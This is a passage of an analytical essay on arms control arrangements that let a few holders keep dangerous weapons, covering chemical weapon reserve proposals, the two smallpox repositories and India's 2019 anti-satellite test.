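Morel's reason was the imbalance between states' stocks during the ten years of destruction. If every state destroyed a tenth of its original stock each year, one that started with 40,000 tons would still have 20,000 after five years, while one that started with 1,000 would have 500, too little to matter. He said that in its early years the convention would, like the NPT, be "a treaty for the disarmament of disarmed countries". On 17 March 1988, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Four Hundred and Forty-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1988), he said that one country should not have a virtual chemical monopoly in Europe, plainly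 meaning the Soviet Union. He also asked what would happen if a state stayed outside the convention and joined only in the eighth year.

France's plan differed from the licensed-few model because it had no fixed list of possessors and no cut-off date. To avoid creating a small group of possessors, it would have let any state hold the weapons until that right expired for everyone at once.

Pakistan's ambassador, Mansur Ahmad, replied the same morning that he was dismayed. He thought secret stockpiles would defeat the purpose of the ban and make members more suspicious of one another. Bernauer reports that most other delegations also objected, because they thought the plan would encourage the weapons to spread and make the convention harder to verify. Morel said the charge about spreading weapons was a misunderstanding, since the stocks would be temporary and under strict controls. But a state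 that had never owned a chemical weapon could have joined the ban and then lawfully built an arsenal. If twenty states had done so, they would have held 20,000 to 40,000 tons between them, about as much as a superpower.

The proposal also served France's own interests, because it would have legalised the chemical weapons capability provided for in France's 1987–92 defence plan. Morel ended his speech by quoting his prime minister's promise that, once chemical weapons were verifiably disappearing, "we will be the first to destroy our own". Fifteen months later, in September 1988, President Mitterrand told the UN that France had no chemical weapons, and withdrew the proposal.

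West Germany and Italy proposed a better way to address the imbalance. Countries with the largest stockpiles would cut them to an agreed level in the first five years, and those with smaller stockpiles would start destroying theirs only afterward. This would have narrowed the gap without anyone making new weapons.

### The American two per cent

In his *Address to the 44th Session of the United Nations General Assembly* on 25 September 1989, Bush (1989) offered to destroy 98 per cent of US chemical weapons in the first eight years of a treaty if the Soviet Union joined it. The United States would destroy the rest within ten years, once every nation capable of building chemical weapons had signed. Even before the treaty was ready, it would eliminate more than 80 per cent of its stockpile if the Soviet Union cut its own to the same level.

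The United States then had about 30,000 tons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Chemical Arms Cuts*, so the remaining 2 per cent would be about 600 tons. Bernauer estimated 500 to 800. The two governments signed an agreement on 1 June 1990 that settled on 500 tons each. Morel had said that a security stock should be at least twice the smallest militarily significant amount, so by French standards the American reserve was barely useful.

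Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the older weapons by 1997, so the 80 per cent cut was a smaller concession than it seemed. The army was meanwhile building "binary" munitions, which keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until use. In the month of the speech, the administration reportedly decided to seek a right to keep producing chemical weapons after the treaty came into force. At the Malta summit in December, Bush offered to drop this demand if Moscow accepted his plan.

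The Soviet Union at first refused to let destruction of the last 2 per cent of stocks depend on who else had joined, but by the following June it had accepted a version of the condition. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Agreement on Destruction and Non-Production of Chemical Weapons* (1990) commits both countries to stop production and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tons by the end of 2002. Stocks would fall to 500 tons by the end of the global treaty's eighth year, and a special conference of its members would then decide whether enough states had joined to justify going to zero.

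Under an agreed statement attached to the text, that conference could decide to eliminate all stockpiles only by a majority that included every attending state that had publicly declared, before 31 December 1991, that it possessed chemical weapons, and had then joined the treaty promptly. Each of these states would therefore have had a veto over total abolition. This is much closer to the NPT than anything France had suggested. Like the NPT, it had a cut-off date, but the date only determined who could postpone the end of possession and gave no state a permanent right to possess.

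### Security, leverage and resentment

The simplest argument for the reserve was that it would serve as insurance, the word Edward Rowny, who advised Bush on arms control, uses in his memoir. Even after Bush had given up the idea, the Heritage Foundation's *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms* argued that an enemy would refrain from a chemical attack only if it expected the United States to retaliate with chemical weapons.

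American officials also hoped that keeping some weapons would press other states to join the treaty. When the Soviet Union proposed in 1989 that the two countries might destroy all their chemical weapons before the treaty came into force, Washington objected that other states would then have less reason to join. The reasoning is that a state outside the treaty gives the superpowers their excuse for keeping the weapons, and can remove that excuse by signing. This could influence a government that particularly feared American nerve gas, but a government at odds with the United States had aircraft, missiles and nuclear weapons to worry about first, and 500 tons of nerve gas would hardly affect its decision.

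The condition also let any single holdout delay abolition for everyone. Bernauer asked how the treaty would define a state "capable" of making chemical weapons, and nobody had a good answer, since the description fits most countries with a modern chemical industry. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have still not joined the convention, so under the terms of Bush's speech the United States could be holding its 500 tons today.

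Morel's complaint about the NPT applies better to the American plan than to the draft he was criticising. States with no chemical weapons would have given up the right to make them, while the two states with the largest arsenals would have kept part of them until they were satisfied with everyone else's behaviour. The Los Angeles Times' *Wiping the Slate Clean* said Washington had made itself "headmaster of the proceedings" and had held up agreement for about twenty months.

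The cut-off date also gave governments a reason to acquire chemical weapons before it, and the agreement of June 1990 left them eighteen months to do so. No state is known to have tried, and building a stockpile from nothing in that time would have been hard. But a state with a secret stockpile could have gained a veto just by announcing it. The designers may have welcomed such announcements, since they wanted states that had chemical weapons to declare them.

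### Why Washington gave it up

On 13 May 1991, Bush dropped the condition and committed the United States to destroying all its chemical weapons within ten years of the treaty taking effect (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). He also renounced their use for any reason, including retaliation. To press other states to join, he proposed that members refuse to trade with non-members in materials related to chemical weapons.

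The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* reported two reasons for abandoning the reserve. The administration now admitted that the reserve was extremely unpopular in Geneva, where only the Soviet Union had endorsed it. The Gulf War, which had ended that February, also suggested that conventional forces could deal with an enemy armed with poison gas. Rowny says instead that Bush gave in to pressure from the media.

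The Gulf War is probably the more important reason, because it weakened the case for keeping a stockpile as insurance. Iraq had used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens, but did not use it against the American-led coalition, which won without using any itself. Conventional strength may have deterred Saddam Hussein, but so may American nuclear weapons, and Admiral David Jeremiah, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the Iraqis might not have had time to move their chemical munitions to the front. Whichever explanation is right, 500 tons of nerve gas would have added little. The United States had so many other ways to retaliate that it did not need this one, just as it had not needed biological weapons when it gave them up in 1969.

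### The convention that followed

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. No member may develop, make, acquire, keep or use chemical weapons, whatever it owned before. Members with stocks had to declare them and destroy them under inspection by a new body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention also limits trade with non-members in certain chemicals, much as Bush had proposed.

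Inspectors also visit civilian factories, because many of the chemicals have legitimate uses and many plants could switch to making weapons (Zanders and French 1999, *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention*). A member that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not, though none did so in the convention's first 25 years. As an exception to the ban, each member may hold up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine or protection against attack.

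Destruction took much longer than ten years. By the end of April 2007, when the ten years were up, members had destroyed almost 32 per cent of more than 71,000 tonnes, according to a paper published by the Center for Strategic Decision Research. Russia finished in 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, which eliminated the last of the world's declared stockpiles.

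Morel's worry was thus tested in practice for some twenty years, while two countries held nearly all the declared chemical weapons and states such as France, Germany and Japan had no usable stocks. None of these states is known to have felt unsafe enough to build chemical weapons. But this was an easy test, because Russia was on fairly good terms with the West for much of that time and was visibly destroying its weapons.

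### Checking for zero

A ban on all stocks is easier to check than a limit. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper 1990) describes how Britain practised inspections for the chemical weapons convention at an air force station that stored nuclear weapons. The hosts did not want visitors to learn how many weapons were there, so they let the inspectors choose any 20 per cent of the bunkers and covered up sensitive objects inside. The inspectors only had to check that nothing in those bunkers was a chemical weapon, so they did not need to count anything.

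Cooper thought this effectively showed that no bunker held chemical weapons, which is a little too confident. A state that had hidden them in a single bunker would escape detection four times in five. But finding any would prove a violation, which is no longer true if the state may lawfully own some.

Suppose a cheating state keeps illegal weapons in five of a site's fifty bunkers, and inspectors enter ten bunkers at random. If the rules permit a stock that fills ten other bunkers, the inspectors have to judge from their sample whether the total is too high.

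| Rule | When inspectors raise the alarm | Cheating state caught | Honest state wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing permitted | One bunker or more with weapons | 69% | 0% |
| Ten bunkers permitted | Three or more | 64% | 31% |
| Ten bunkers permitted | Four or more | 34% | 10% |

With the limit in place, inspectors can either accuse nearly a third of honest states or miss about two-thirds of those that cheat. Neither error rate is tolerable if an accusation may lead to sanctions.

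A well-designed limit can avoid much of this. The agreement of 1990 allowed each superpower at most eight storage sites and let each inspect and inventory the other's sites every year. Weapons anywhere else would have been a violation, just as under a ban. The French plan lacked this protection because the locations stayed in their envelopes. An inspector who found nerve gas in an unexpected place would first have had to ask whether it was part of the lawful stock.

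Even if a state declares its storage sites, letting it keep a stockpile makes other evidence of cheating less useful. The Los Angeles Times (1990) noted that delivering chemical weapons takes special equipment and trained troops, which a state could hardly arrange without detection. Under a total ban, a unit practising to fire nerve-gas shells would be a sign of cheating, but a state allowed a stockpile could say that it was maintaining its reserve. Similarly, if a production plant may lawfully replace old munitions, its staff and purchases of raw materials give the state some cover for making more.

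### Syria and Russia

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes, which other countries helped to remove and destroy, but it had not declared everything. OPCW investigators later blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks in 2017 and 2018, including one with chlorine at Douma that killed 43 people. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors back, and in 2025 the OPCW said that more than a hundred sites might have been part of the programme.

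Six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stocks, someone used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, against the former spy Sergei Skripal in England. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin had authorised the attack. The OPCW has found riot-control gas, which the convention forbids as a method of warfare, in samples from the front in Ukraine. Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that Russian forces were also widely using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Russia denies all of this.

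These serious failures support the objection, which opponents made from the start, that the ban would disarm the United States while others could keep weapons illegally. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty* was among the critiques that made this case. But a licensed reserve would probably have changed little. No American president would have used nerve gas in response to chlorine in Douma or tear gas in a Ukrainian trench. A licence would not have helped inspectors find the weapons either, because chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical that Syria could lawfully own, and a few grams of Novichok, enough for a murder, are easy to hide.

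The ban made it a violation merely to possess the Syrian sarin and the Russian Novichok, as the biological ban had done for the Soviet programme, but punishment depended on politics. The United States struck Syrian targets with missiles in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018. Britain and France had no chemical arsenals, and so no exclusive hold on the weapons to protect. The same was true of most members of the Australia Group, which has coordinated export controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons since 1985. Russia, which had owned the largest declared stockpile, used its veto in November 2017 to end the UN inquiry into who was gassing Syrians.

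## Smallpox virus: two permitted laboratories

Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are allowed to keep live smallpox virus (variola). They hold it for research under World Health Organization (WHO) oversight, and neither country may lawfully use it as a weapon. This is the main difference from the licensed-few model, in which the possessors keep a weapon for the advantage it gives them. But the list of holders is short and fixed, so the case is a good test of whether authorised holders can keep something dangerous contained.

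### Why Atlanta and Moscow

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Countries stopped routine vaccination, so fewer people were immune each year and the samples left in freezers became more dangerous.

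In the mid-1970s, WHO knew of about 75 laboratories that held the virus. It asked them to destroy their samples or send them to one of two centres, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta and a research institute in Moscow. Both had served as reference laboratories for the eradication campaign, identifying samples from around the world. The choice was also easy to defend politically. The campaign had achieved little until the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a stronger effort in 1966, according to Talk With Rattan's *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025).

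Britain sent its last samples to Atlanta in 1982, and South Africa destroyed its own the next year. By the mid-1980s WHO had gathered all the stocks it knew of in the two centres. In 1994 Russia moved its collection to Vector, a Siberian laboratory where Soviet scientists had worked on smallpox as a weapon.

The other laboratories gave up the virus with little need for threats or payment. In Verdier's terms they were easy cases, because most had little use for a sample after smallpox was eradicated, and a leak would have been a catastrophe.

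### The Birmingham infection

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with smallpox. She worked on the floor above a laboratory where the virologist Henry Bedson studied the virus. She died on 11 September. Her mother caught the disease and recovered, and Bedson killed himself during the outbreak. A government inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a service duct. Magistrates later cleared the university of safety offences, and the route remains uncertain.

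Bedson held the virus openly and with official approval. WHO had already told him that his building fell short of its standards, and he was hurrying to finish his experiments before the laboratory gave up smallpox at the end of the year. There had been a warning in London in 1973, when a laboratory assistant caught smallpox and passed it to two hospital visitors, who both died.

Permission did not make these laboratories safe, but the accidents are a good argument for having fewer laboratories. The other holders gave up their stocks more quickly after the Birmingham accident. If each laboratory had a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing the virus in any year (an invented figure), 75 laboratories would have a 98 per cent chance of at least one release over fifty years, and two laboratories would have just under a 10 per cent chance.

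This case for having few holders applies whether or not they want to keep others out. The biosafety expert Richard Ebright made it for dangerous germs in general in 2014, after the CDC had potentially exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax. He told a congressional hearing that the United States should cut the number of laboratories permitted to handle such germs from about 1,500 to about 50 (Taipei Times, 2014).

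Neither repository is known to have released smallpox since the mid-1980s. This is only limited reassurance, because two laboratories over forty years make only about 80 laboratory-years. Even if each had a 1 per cent chance of a release every year, which would be alarmingly high, the chance of no release in that time would be about 45 per cent.

### What the inspectors see

In 2007 the World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, told WHO to inspect both repositories every two years. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists eight visits to Atlanta and seven to Vector since 2009. Several of these visits were late. More than four and a half years passed between the visits to Vector in February 2019 and October 2023, a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

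WHO (2018) describes a five-day visit to Atlanta by international experts in May 2017, including one full day in the high-containment laboratory and its supporting areas. The CDC had shut down and decontaminated the laboratory, so the team could reach places that are normally hard to enter but saw nobody working with the virus. They watched archived video of staff moving material instead. Only two of the experts could enter the long-term storage area. Two representatives of the Russian repository came as observers.

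The team found nothing that needed immediate correction, but it had some minor complaints. Trainers were not consistently signing training records, and the CDC had not produced a fumigation document the inspectors had asked for. The CDC was also replacing the air-hose connectors on its protective suits because the old ones had repeatedly trapped people's gloves.

Both governments accept more scrutiny of these laboratories than the NPT requires for their nuclear sites. But the inspectors check the safety of the declared samples and do not search the rest of either country for undeclared ones.

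The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). Thomas Frieden, a former director of the CDC, had warned that the country needed to be a member to inspect the Russian laboratory. WHO's inspectors still visited Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May, and WHO (2026) again reported no problem that needed immediate correction. However, the United States no longer has a vote in the Assembly that decides whether the stocks should exist.

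### Three missed deadlines

WHO originally planned to destroy the stocks in 1993, according to Grant's *WHO punts on smallpox*. In 1996 the Assembly chose a new date, June 1999. In 1999 its members allowed "temporary retention" until 2002 at the latest, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001). In 2002 they extended retention again without setting a date for destruction.

In 1990 the United States offered to destroy its stocks once scientists had sequenced the virus, and it supported the 1996 decision. The Clinton administration reversed that position in April 1999, and the United States then joined Russia in arguing to keep the stocks, at one point in what Dawn called a "stormy discussion". In 2011, 27 countries backed the American view that the world needed more vaccines and drugs before the stocks were destroyed, while seven backed the opposition led by Iran, according to CPHI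 Online's *WHO Meeting Decides to Delay Smallpox Demolition*. The members agreed to return to the question in 2014 and reaffirmed that the stocks should eventually be destroyed.

The current position is more favourable to the two holders. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for research, with a review in 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. WHO's *Progress reports*, sent to the Assembly in 2025, include the committee's advice that both centres continue developing smallpox drugs.

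Unlike the NPT's disarmament clause, which has no deadline, the decisions on smallpox set three dates for destroying the virus, but both holders still have it. The Assembly's resolutions are not binding, and the other members could not in practice have enforced a date against two great powers, even if most of them had wanted to.

### Should the two laboratories destroy it?

The main scientific argument for keeping live smallpox virus is that researchers need it to develop antiviral drugs. Most members of WHO's advisory committee held this view in 2018, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). Smallpox vaccines use a milder relative of the virus, and most members saw no need for live smallpox virus in developing safer ones, beyond studies already approved. They disagreed about whether work on diagnostic tests still required it.

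In 1999 an American expert panel, quoted in the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024), called antivirals the "most compelling reason" for keeping the virus in the long term. The United States approved the first smallpox antiviral, tecovirimat, in 2018. The committee then wanted a second that worked differently, and the United States approved one, brincidofovir, in 2021. In November 2024 the committee was still recommending more antivirals.

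The committee had some grounds for caution, though a critic can fairly ask what result would ever be enough. Doctors have used tecovirimat against mpox, a related disease, and in rare cases the virus became resistant during long treatment. In 2024, a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo found that the drug did not make mpox lesions heal faster.

Scientists with access to the virus have tended to see more uses for it. Grant's *Researchers* reports that Inger Damon of the CDC and two colleagues urged WHO to delay destroying the virus because research remained to be done. Gareth Williams, a physician who has written about smallpox, thought the intact virus "pretty redundant as a research tool". In an article summarised in The Scientist's *Time to Destroy Remaining Smallpox Virus?*, he argued that laboratories had sequenced many strains and could make the important proteins separately.

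Supporters of retention also describe the stocks as insurance. Destroying the declared stocks would not remove the danger from any samples a government has hidden, and it would make new treatments harder to test. An outbreak would supply plenty of virus from patients, but that is a weak argument against keeping stocks for drug research, since developing a drug takes years.

One argument for destroying the virus at Atlanta and Vector is that it could no longer be stolen or accidentally released from either laboratory. D. A. Henderson, who led the eradication campaign, also argued that destruction would set an example. Once everyone had promised to have none, governments could treat anyone who kept the virus as guilty of a crime against humanity. Meselson reasoned similarly about biological weapons. A state that already hides smallpox would probably ignore the example, but a state that had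 not yet decided whether to have the virus might be influenced by it.

Gronvall and Sell, in *Destroy All Samples of the Smallpox Virus*, argued for destruction in 2022, when Russia was spreading false rumours about secret weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Such rumours are surely easier to believe about a country that keeps the smallpox virus.

The risk may also fall unevenly across countries. The People's Health Movement, a network of health campaigners, doubts in *Smallpox eradication* that countries would share vaccines fairly in an outbreak. In 2018 WHO had 2.8 million doses in Switzerland and pledges of 27 million more to send where they were needed, roughly 5 per cent of the estimated 600 to 700 million doses worldwide. WHO's immunisation advisers thought this might be enough, because only patients' contacts and those responding to the outbreak would need vaccinating.

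### The vials near Washington

In 2014 a government scientist clearing out a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus near Washington found vials that had been there for decades. Sixteen were labeled as variola, the smallpox virus, or suspected of containing it. Tests found the virus in six, and it was still viable in all six. One strain was previously unknown. The discovery prompted inquiries by Congress, the CDC and the FBI (Grens, *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems*). After the tests, laboratory staff destroyed the samples in front of WHO witnesses.

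For about thirty years, the United States believed that its only smallpox was in Atlanta, unaware that there were also vials in one of its own cold rooms some 900 kilometres away. It was acting in good faith and had every reason to want an accurate count. Inspecting Atlanta more carefully would not have revealed the vials. If this could happen to an authorised holder with strong regulators, it could have happened in any of the dozens of countries whose laboratories once handled the virus.

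### Making a virus from information

In January 2018 David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues reported that they had made horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from its genetic sequence rather than from a natural sample. Evans had twice inspected the smallpox laboratory in Atlanta and had served on WHO's advisory panel.

Scientists published the genetic sequence of smallpox in the 1990s, and by 2016 WHO's members were discussing the possibility that someone could recreate the virus from public information with common laboratory procedures. The synthesis of horsepox made that possibility much harder to dismiss. In CIDRAP News' *National Academies report says US not ready for intentional, accidental smallpox outbreak*, Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, said the idea that only two laboratories have the virus "doesn't hold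 any water anymore". He also thinks North Korea may have smallpox.

A complete list of vials would show who has the old virus, but not who could make a new one. Anyone may have copied the virus's genetic sequence, and inspectors cannot retrieve those copies. Recreating smallpox would still take deliberate, skilled work. Gavi's *Can an ancient virus be brought back to life?* (2026) explains that researchers who recovered smallpox DNA from two people buried in Chile some 500 years ago did not bring a virus back to life. Governments can therefore still control the skills, equipment and DNA manufacturing that the work requires, but these are far more widespread than smallpox samples.

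WHO has tried to extend its rules to smallpox DNA. It recommends that only the two repositories hold more than 20 per cent of the virus's genetic material, and that nobody try to produce live virus from DNA. These recommendations bind a laboratory only if its own government writes them into law.

Synthesis weakens both the case for destroying the stocks and the case for keeping them. Destroying them would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone, and keeping them is less valuable as insurance if scientists could remake the virus in an emergency. An accident could still happen at Atlanta or Vector, and people still want better drugs, but the fate of the two collections matters less to the world's safety than it did in 1993.

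### Have the holders kept others out?

WHO did most of the work of collecting the virus, and most laboratories gave up theirs willingly. The United States worried that Iraq and North Korea had kept some. After the attacks of September 2001, it bought enough vaccine for every American and vaccinated hundreds of thousands of its soldiers. The aim was more to protect against a hostile state with smallpox than to keep a state from having it. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators searched Iraq and found no evidence that it had the virus.

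Since 1999 the United States and Russia have worked hardest, and most successfully, to keep their own stocks of the virus. This is unsurprising, because being allowed to hold the virus gives neither country a military advantage that a third holder would reduce. Both have reason to fear smallpox elsewhere, but so does every country whose population is no longer immune.

The two holders have been more useful as a check on each other, by sending observers to join inspections. Evans values the visits partly because "it keeps people talking to each other". But according to an American intelligence assessment, Russia probably hides some smallpox for military use, which would make one of the two authorised holders the leading suspect for keeping a secret stock. WHO's inspectors cannot check this, because they visit Vector to examine the declared collection. Their last visit was in November 2025.

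## Anti-satellite weapons: testing before the door closes

When states want a weapon, expecting a cut-off date for acquiring it can make them hurry to get it. Nobody rushed to become one of the two permitted holders of smallpox virus, because hardly anyone wanted it. But an expected cut-off may be part of why India destroyed one of its own satellites in March 2019.

### The Indian test

A direct-ascent anti-satellite weapon is a missile that releases a small homing vehicle to ram a satellite. The technology is close to that of missile defence, and India used an interceptor from its missile defence programme in its test. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit but does not ban these missiles.

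India launched the target, a 740-kilogram satellite called Microsat-R, in January 2019. A first attempt to hit it on 12 February failed thirty seconds into the flight, according to Secure World Foundation's *Indian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). On 27 March a second interceptor struck it at a height of about 300 kilometres, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the success on television. Only the United States, Russia and China had done the same before.

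India chose a low orbit so that the debris would soon fall back and burn up. G. Satheesh Reddy, the head of India's defence research agency, the DRDO, said all of it would be gone within 45 days, according to Business Standard's *Post-ASAT, India sees role in drafting space laws* (2019). But the collision threw some pieces above 1,000 kilometres. The foundation counts 130 trackable pieces and reports that they took over three years to come down. China's test of January 2007, at 865 kilometres, created over 3,500 trackable pieces, and more than 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later.

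### Was India trying to qualify?

India had missed the NPT's cut-off date and had complained of "nuclear apartheid" ever since. The best evidence that this experience influenced its space policy dates from eight years before its anti-satellite test, too early to be a justification made up afterwards. Gopalaswamy and Kampani (2011) reported in *Piggybacking Anti-Satellite Technologies on Ballistic Missile Defense* that many Indian strategic analysts were already calling for tests because they feared a space treaty that would again separate "haves" from "have nots". The engineers were less keen because they worried about debris and thought missile defence trials would prove most of the technology anyway.

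Indian officials came close to confirming the motive. The foreign ministry, in answers reproduced in the Consulate General of India, Shanghai's *Frequently Asked Questions on Mission Shakti* (2019), said that India expected to help draft future law on weapons in space as a "major space faring nation with proven space technology". Pankaj Saran, the deputy national security adviser, repeated the point ten days later. *Mission Shakti cements India's position at the 'Space NPT' high table*, an article by an Indian defence writer in ThePrint, took "proven space technology" to mean the ability to hit satellites. That is a reasonable reading, but the ministry did not claim that India should be exempt from the rules it helped to write.

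Outside analysts mostly accept that India wanted to prove its anti-satellite weapon before any ban on such tests. *India's ASAT Test* (Tellis, 2019) lists this as one of three aims, and the Secure World Foundation considers it probably a prime motive.

However, no ban was close. A UN group of experts from 25 countries was discussing an arms race in space in Geneva that same month, but it broke up without agreeing on a report. India's Permanent Mission to the UN said it was disappointed. Business Standard suggested that India wanted to present the group with a fait accompli, but Tellis dates India's decision to about two years before the test, so the overlap was probably a coincidence.

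Most accounts put China first among India's reasons. China's 2007 test showed that India's satellites were vulnerable to a neighbour it had fought in a war, and Indian officers and scientists soon called for a similar weapon. Satish Chandra, a former deputy national security adviser, explained India's 2019 test entirely as deterrence in an article for the Vivekananda International Foundation. He compared it to India's 1998 nuclear tests and did not mention a future treaty.

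Yet the weapon is a rather poor deterrent. Tellis argues that China would be more likely to jam, blind or hack Indian satellites than to destroy them, and that India could not credibly threaten to respond to jamming by destroying a satellite and creating a cloud of debris.

China's test also does not explain why India waited twelve years. According to *Still Lost in Space?* (Stroikos, 2023), the DRDO was ready by 2012, but the government at the time refused permission and Modi later gave it. The test took place during a general election campaign, and the opposition accused him of using it to win votes. Tellis doubts that this was the motive, because the decision was made early and an attempt had already failed in February. But anyone planning a test in 2017 knew that an election was due by May 2019. Stroikos also cites national prestige and the DRDO's wish to repair a reputation damaged by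 failures on other projects.

There is fairly good evidence that India wanted to qualify before a treaty, but only weak evidence that this was the deciding reason. China's test best explains why India wanted the weapon, and Modi's arrival explains why the government approved a test. The wish to qualify may explain why one success was enough. Reddy said afterwards that India needed no more tests in that orbit, though he did not rule out higher ones. Armed forces that meant to rely on the weapon would probably have wanted several successes. But one success would also have been enough for prestige or an election campaign.

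### Why announcing a list rewards haste

Suppose a state thinks there is a chance *p* of a treaty that exempts only those that have already shown the weapon. Let *V* be the value to that state of being exempt instead of excluded, and *C* the cost of a test in money, criticism and debris, less any military benefit. The state gains by testing if

*p* × *V* > *C*

In an invented example, *V* is 100. If nobody has proposed a treaty and the state puts the chance, *p*, at 3 percent, it will test only if the cost is below 3. If the great powers then announce that they will license whoever has the weapon in two years, *p* might rise to 60 percent, and the state would test at any cost below 60, twenty times the earlier limit.

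When a test is cheap, even a small chance of a treaty that would exclude later testers is reason enough to carry one out. Indian analysts began to worry about a cut-off date for anti-satellite weapons before anyone had proposed one. They were reasoning from the NPT, which recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested before 1967.

One state's success also raises *V* for its rivals, since exclusion is worst for a state whose neighbour is exempt. Once India had qualified, Pakistan had more to lose from a treaty that exempted India but not Pakistan. Tellis thinks far more countries could destroy a satellite than the four that have done it, so announcing such a treaty could set off a series of tests, each leaving debris that endangers everyone's satellites. The exemption would then favour governments willing to act quickly and ignore the harm, and such governments are poorly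 suited to hold a dangerous weapon.

### Three remedies and their weaknesses

A treaty can set a cutoff date that has already passed, as the NPT did. States then have no reason to rush a test in order to qualify, as long as they believe that the date and its consequences are fixed. India's experience gives them reason to doubt this, because India missed the NPT's date and still won an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules in 2008. Even if a past date prevents a race for one weapon, the states it excludes learn to test the next one early.

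The possessors could instead settle the list in secret. That would prevent a rush only until the news got out, at the latest when the excluded states read the treaty before signing it, and it would not calm states that already suspected such a deal. The excluded states may also reject a text they had no part in writing. Stroikos notes that India opposed a European code of conduct for space mainly because Europe had not asked it to help draft the code, even though the code served Indian interests.

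Compensation reduces *V* by reducing what states lose when they are excluded. Possessors could offer satellite data, cheap launches, security guarantees or a say in drafting the rules. It is hard to decide which states to compensate. If possessors offer the same to every state that stays out, most of the compensation goes to states that would never have tested. If they compensate only states close to a weapon, other states have a reason to get close.

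The possessors may also stop providing the benefits they promised once the deadline has passed and the excluded states have lost their chance to join them. Many NPT members think the nuclear states did something similar with their promise to disarm. India wanted recognition as a leading space power, which would mean less if many other states received it too.

A cutoff date in the past, combined with lasting compensation, would probably work best, but the NPT offered roughly that and India still refused to join.

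### The American pledge and the UN vote

Negotiators can avoid most of this by dropping the list and applying one rule to everyone. An example of this approach followed Russia's destruction of a satellite in November 2021, which created more than 1,800 trackable pieces of debris. On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, and asked other countries to make the same promise. Countries had conducted 16 destructive anti-satellite tests since 1968, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022).

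On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make this pledge. Resolution 77/41 is not binding, so a vote for it does not commit a state to the pledge. Sooi (2023) found in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* that only 37 states had made the pledge by October 2023. A South African official told Sooi that many developing countries lack the technical and legal experts to work out what they would be promising.

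Russia, China, Iran, Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Nicaragua and Syria voted against. India and Pakistan were among those that abstained.

| State that has destroyed a satellite | Most recent time | Vote in 2022 | Pledged by October 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2008 | For | Yes |
| China | 2007 | Against | No |
| India | 2019 | Abstained | No |
| Russia | 2021 | Against | No |

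Of the four states that have destroyed a satellite, only the United States pledged to follow a rule that made it harder for a fifth to prove the same ability. If possessors want to keep others out, all four should have welcomed it. The other states that pledged had never destroyed a satellite, so they had no exclusive position to protect, but many relied on satellites that debris could hit.

India said it abstained because it preferred a legally binding agreement. Satyanath shows in *India's space security policy, part 1* that India has long held this position. In 1986 India and five other countries called on the superpowers to stop testing anti-satellite weapons and eventually to ban them. Russia and China also want a binding treaty and have proposed one against placing weapons in space, which the United States rejects. But a Russian expert told Sooi that Russia had voted no partly because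 its adversaries were promoting the resolution.

### Does a moratorium protect those that have already tested?

Iran argued that if every state accepted the pledge, those that already had the weapon would gain an advantage and developing countries would suffer discrimination. Russia complained that some states would be left without a shield while others kept a sword, although Russia itself has both. A Chinese expert interviewed by Sooi made the case most carefully, arguing that a state that has already destroyed a satellite does not need to do so again to show that it can, so it gives up less by taking the pledge than a state that has never tried.

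The expert is right about the difference in cost, but the pledge leaves a newcomer much freedom. A state that makes it may still develop and build the weapon, and even use it in war. It can also practise against a ballistic missile or an imaginary target in space. China has run tests without debris since 2007 and called them missile defence tests. Satyanath thinks the moratorium helps India more than it hinders it, because India could continue such tests too.

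This approach does not give a newcomer public proof that its weapon works. According to Tellis, India's government valued such proof so highly in 2019 that it rejected a fly-past as unconvincing. The moratorium therefore preserves an advantage in reputation more than in technology. This is a much smaller privilege than the NPT gives its five recognised possessors, but a government that expects a binding test ban still has some reason to test before the ban takes effect.

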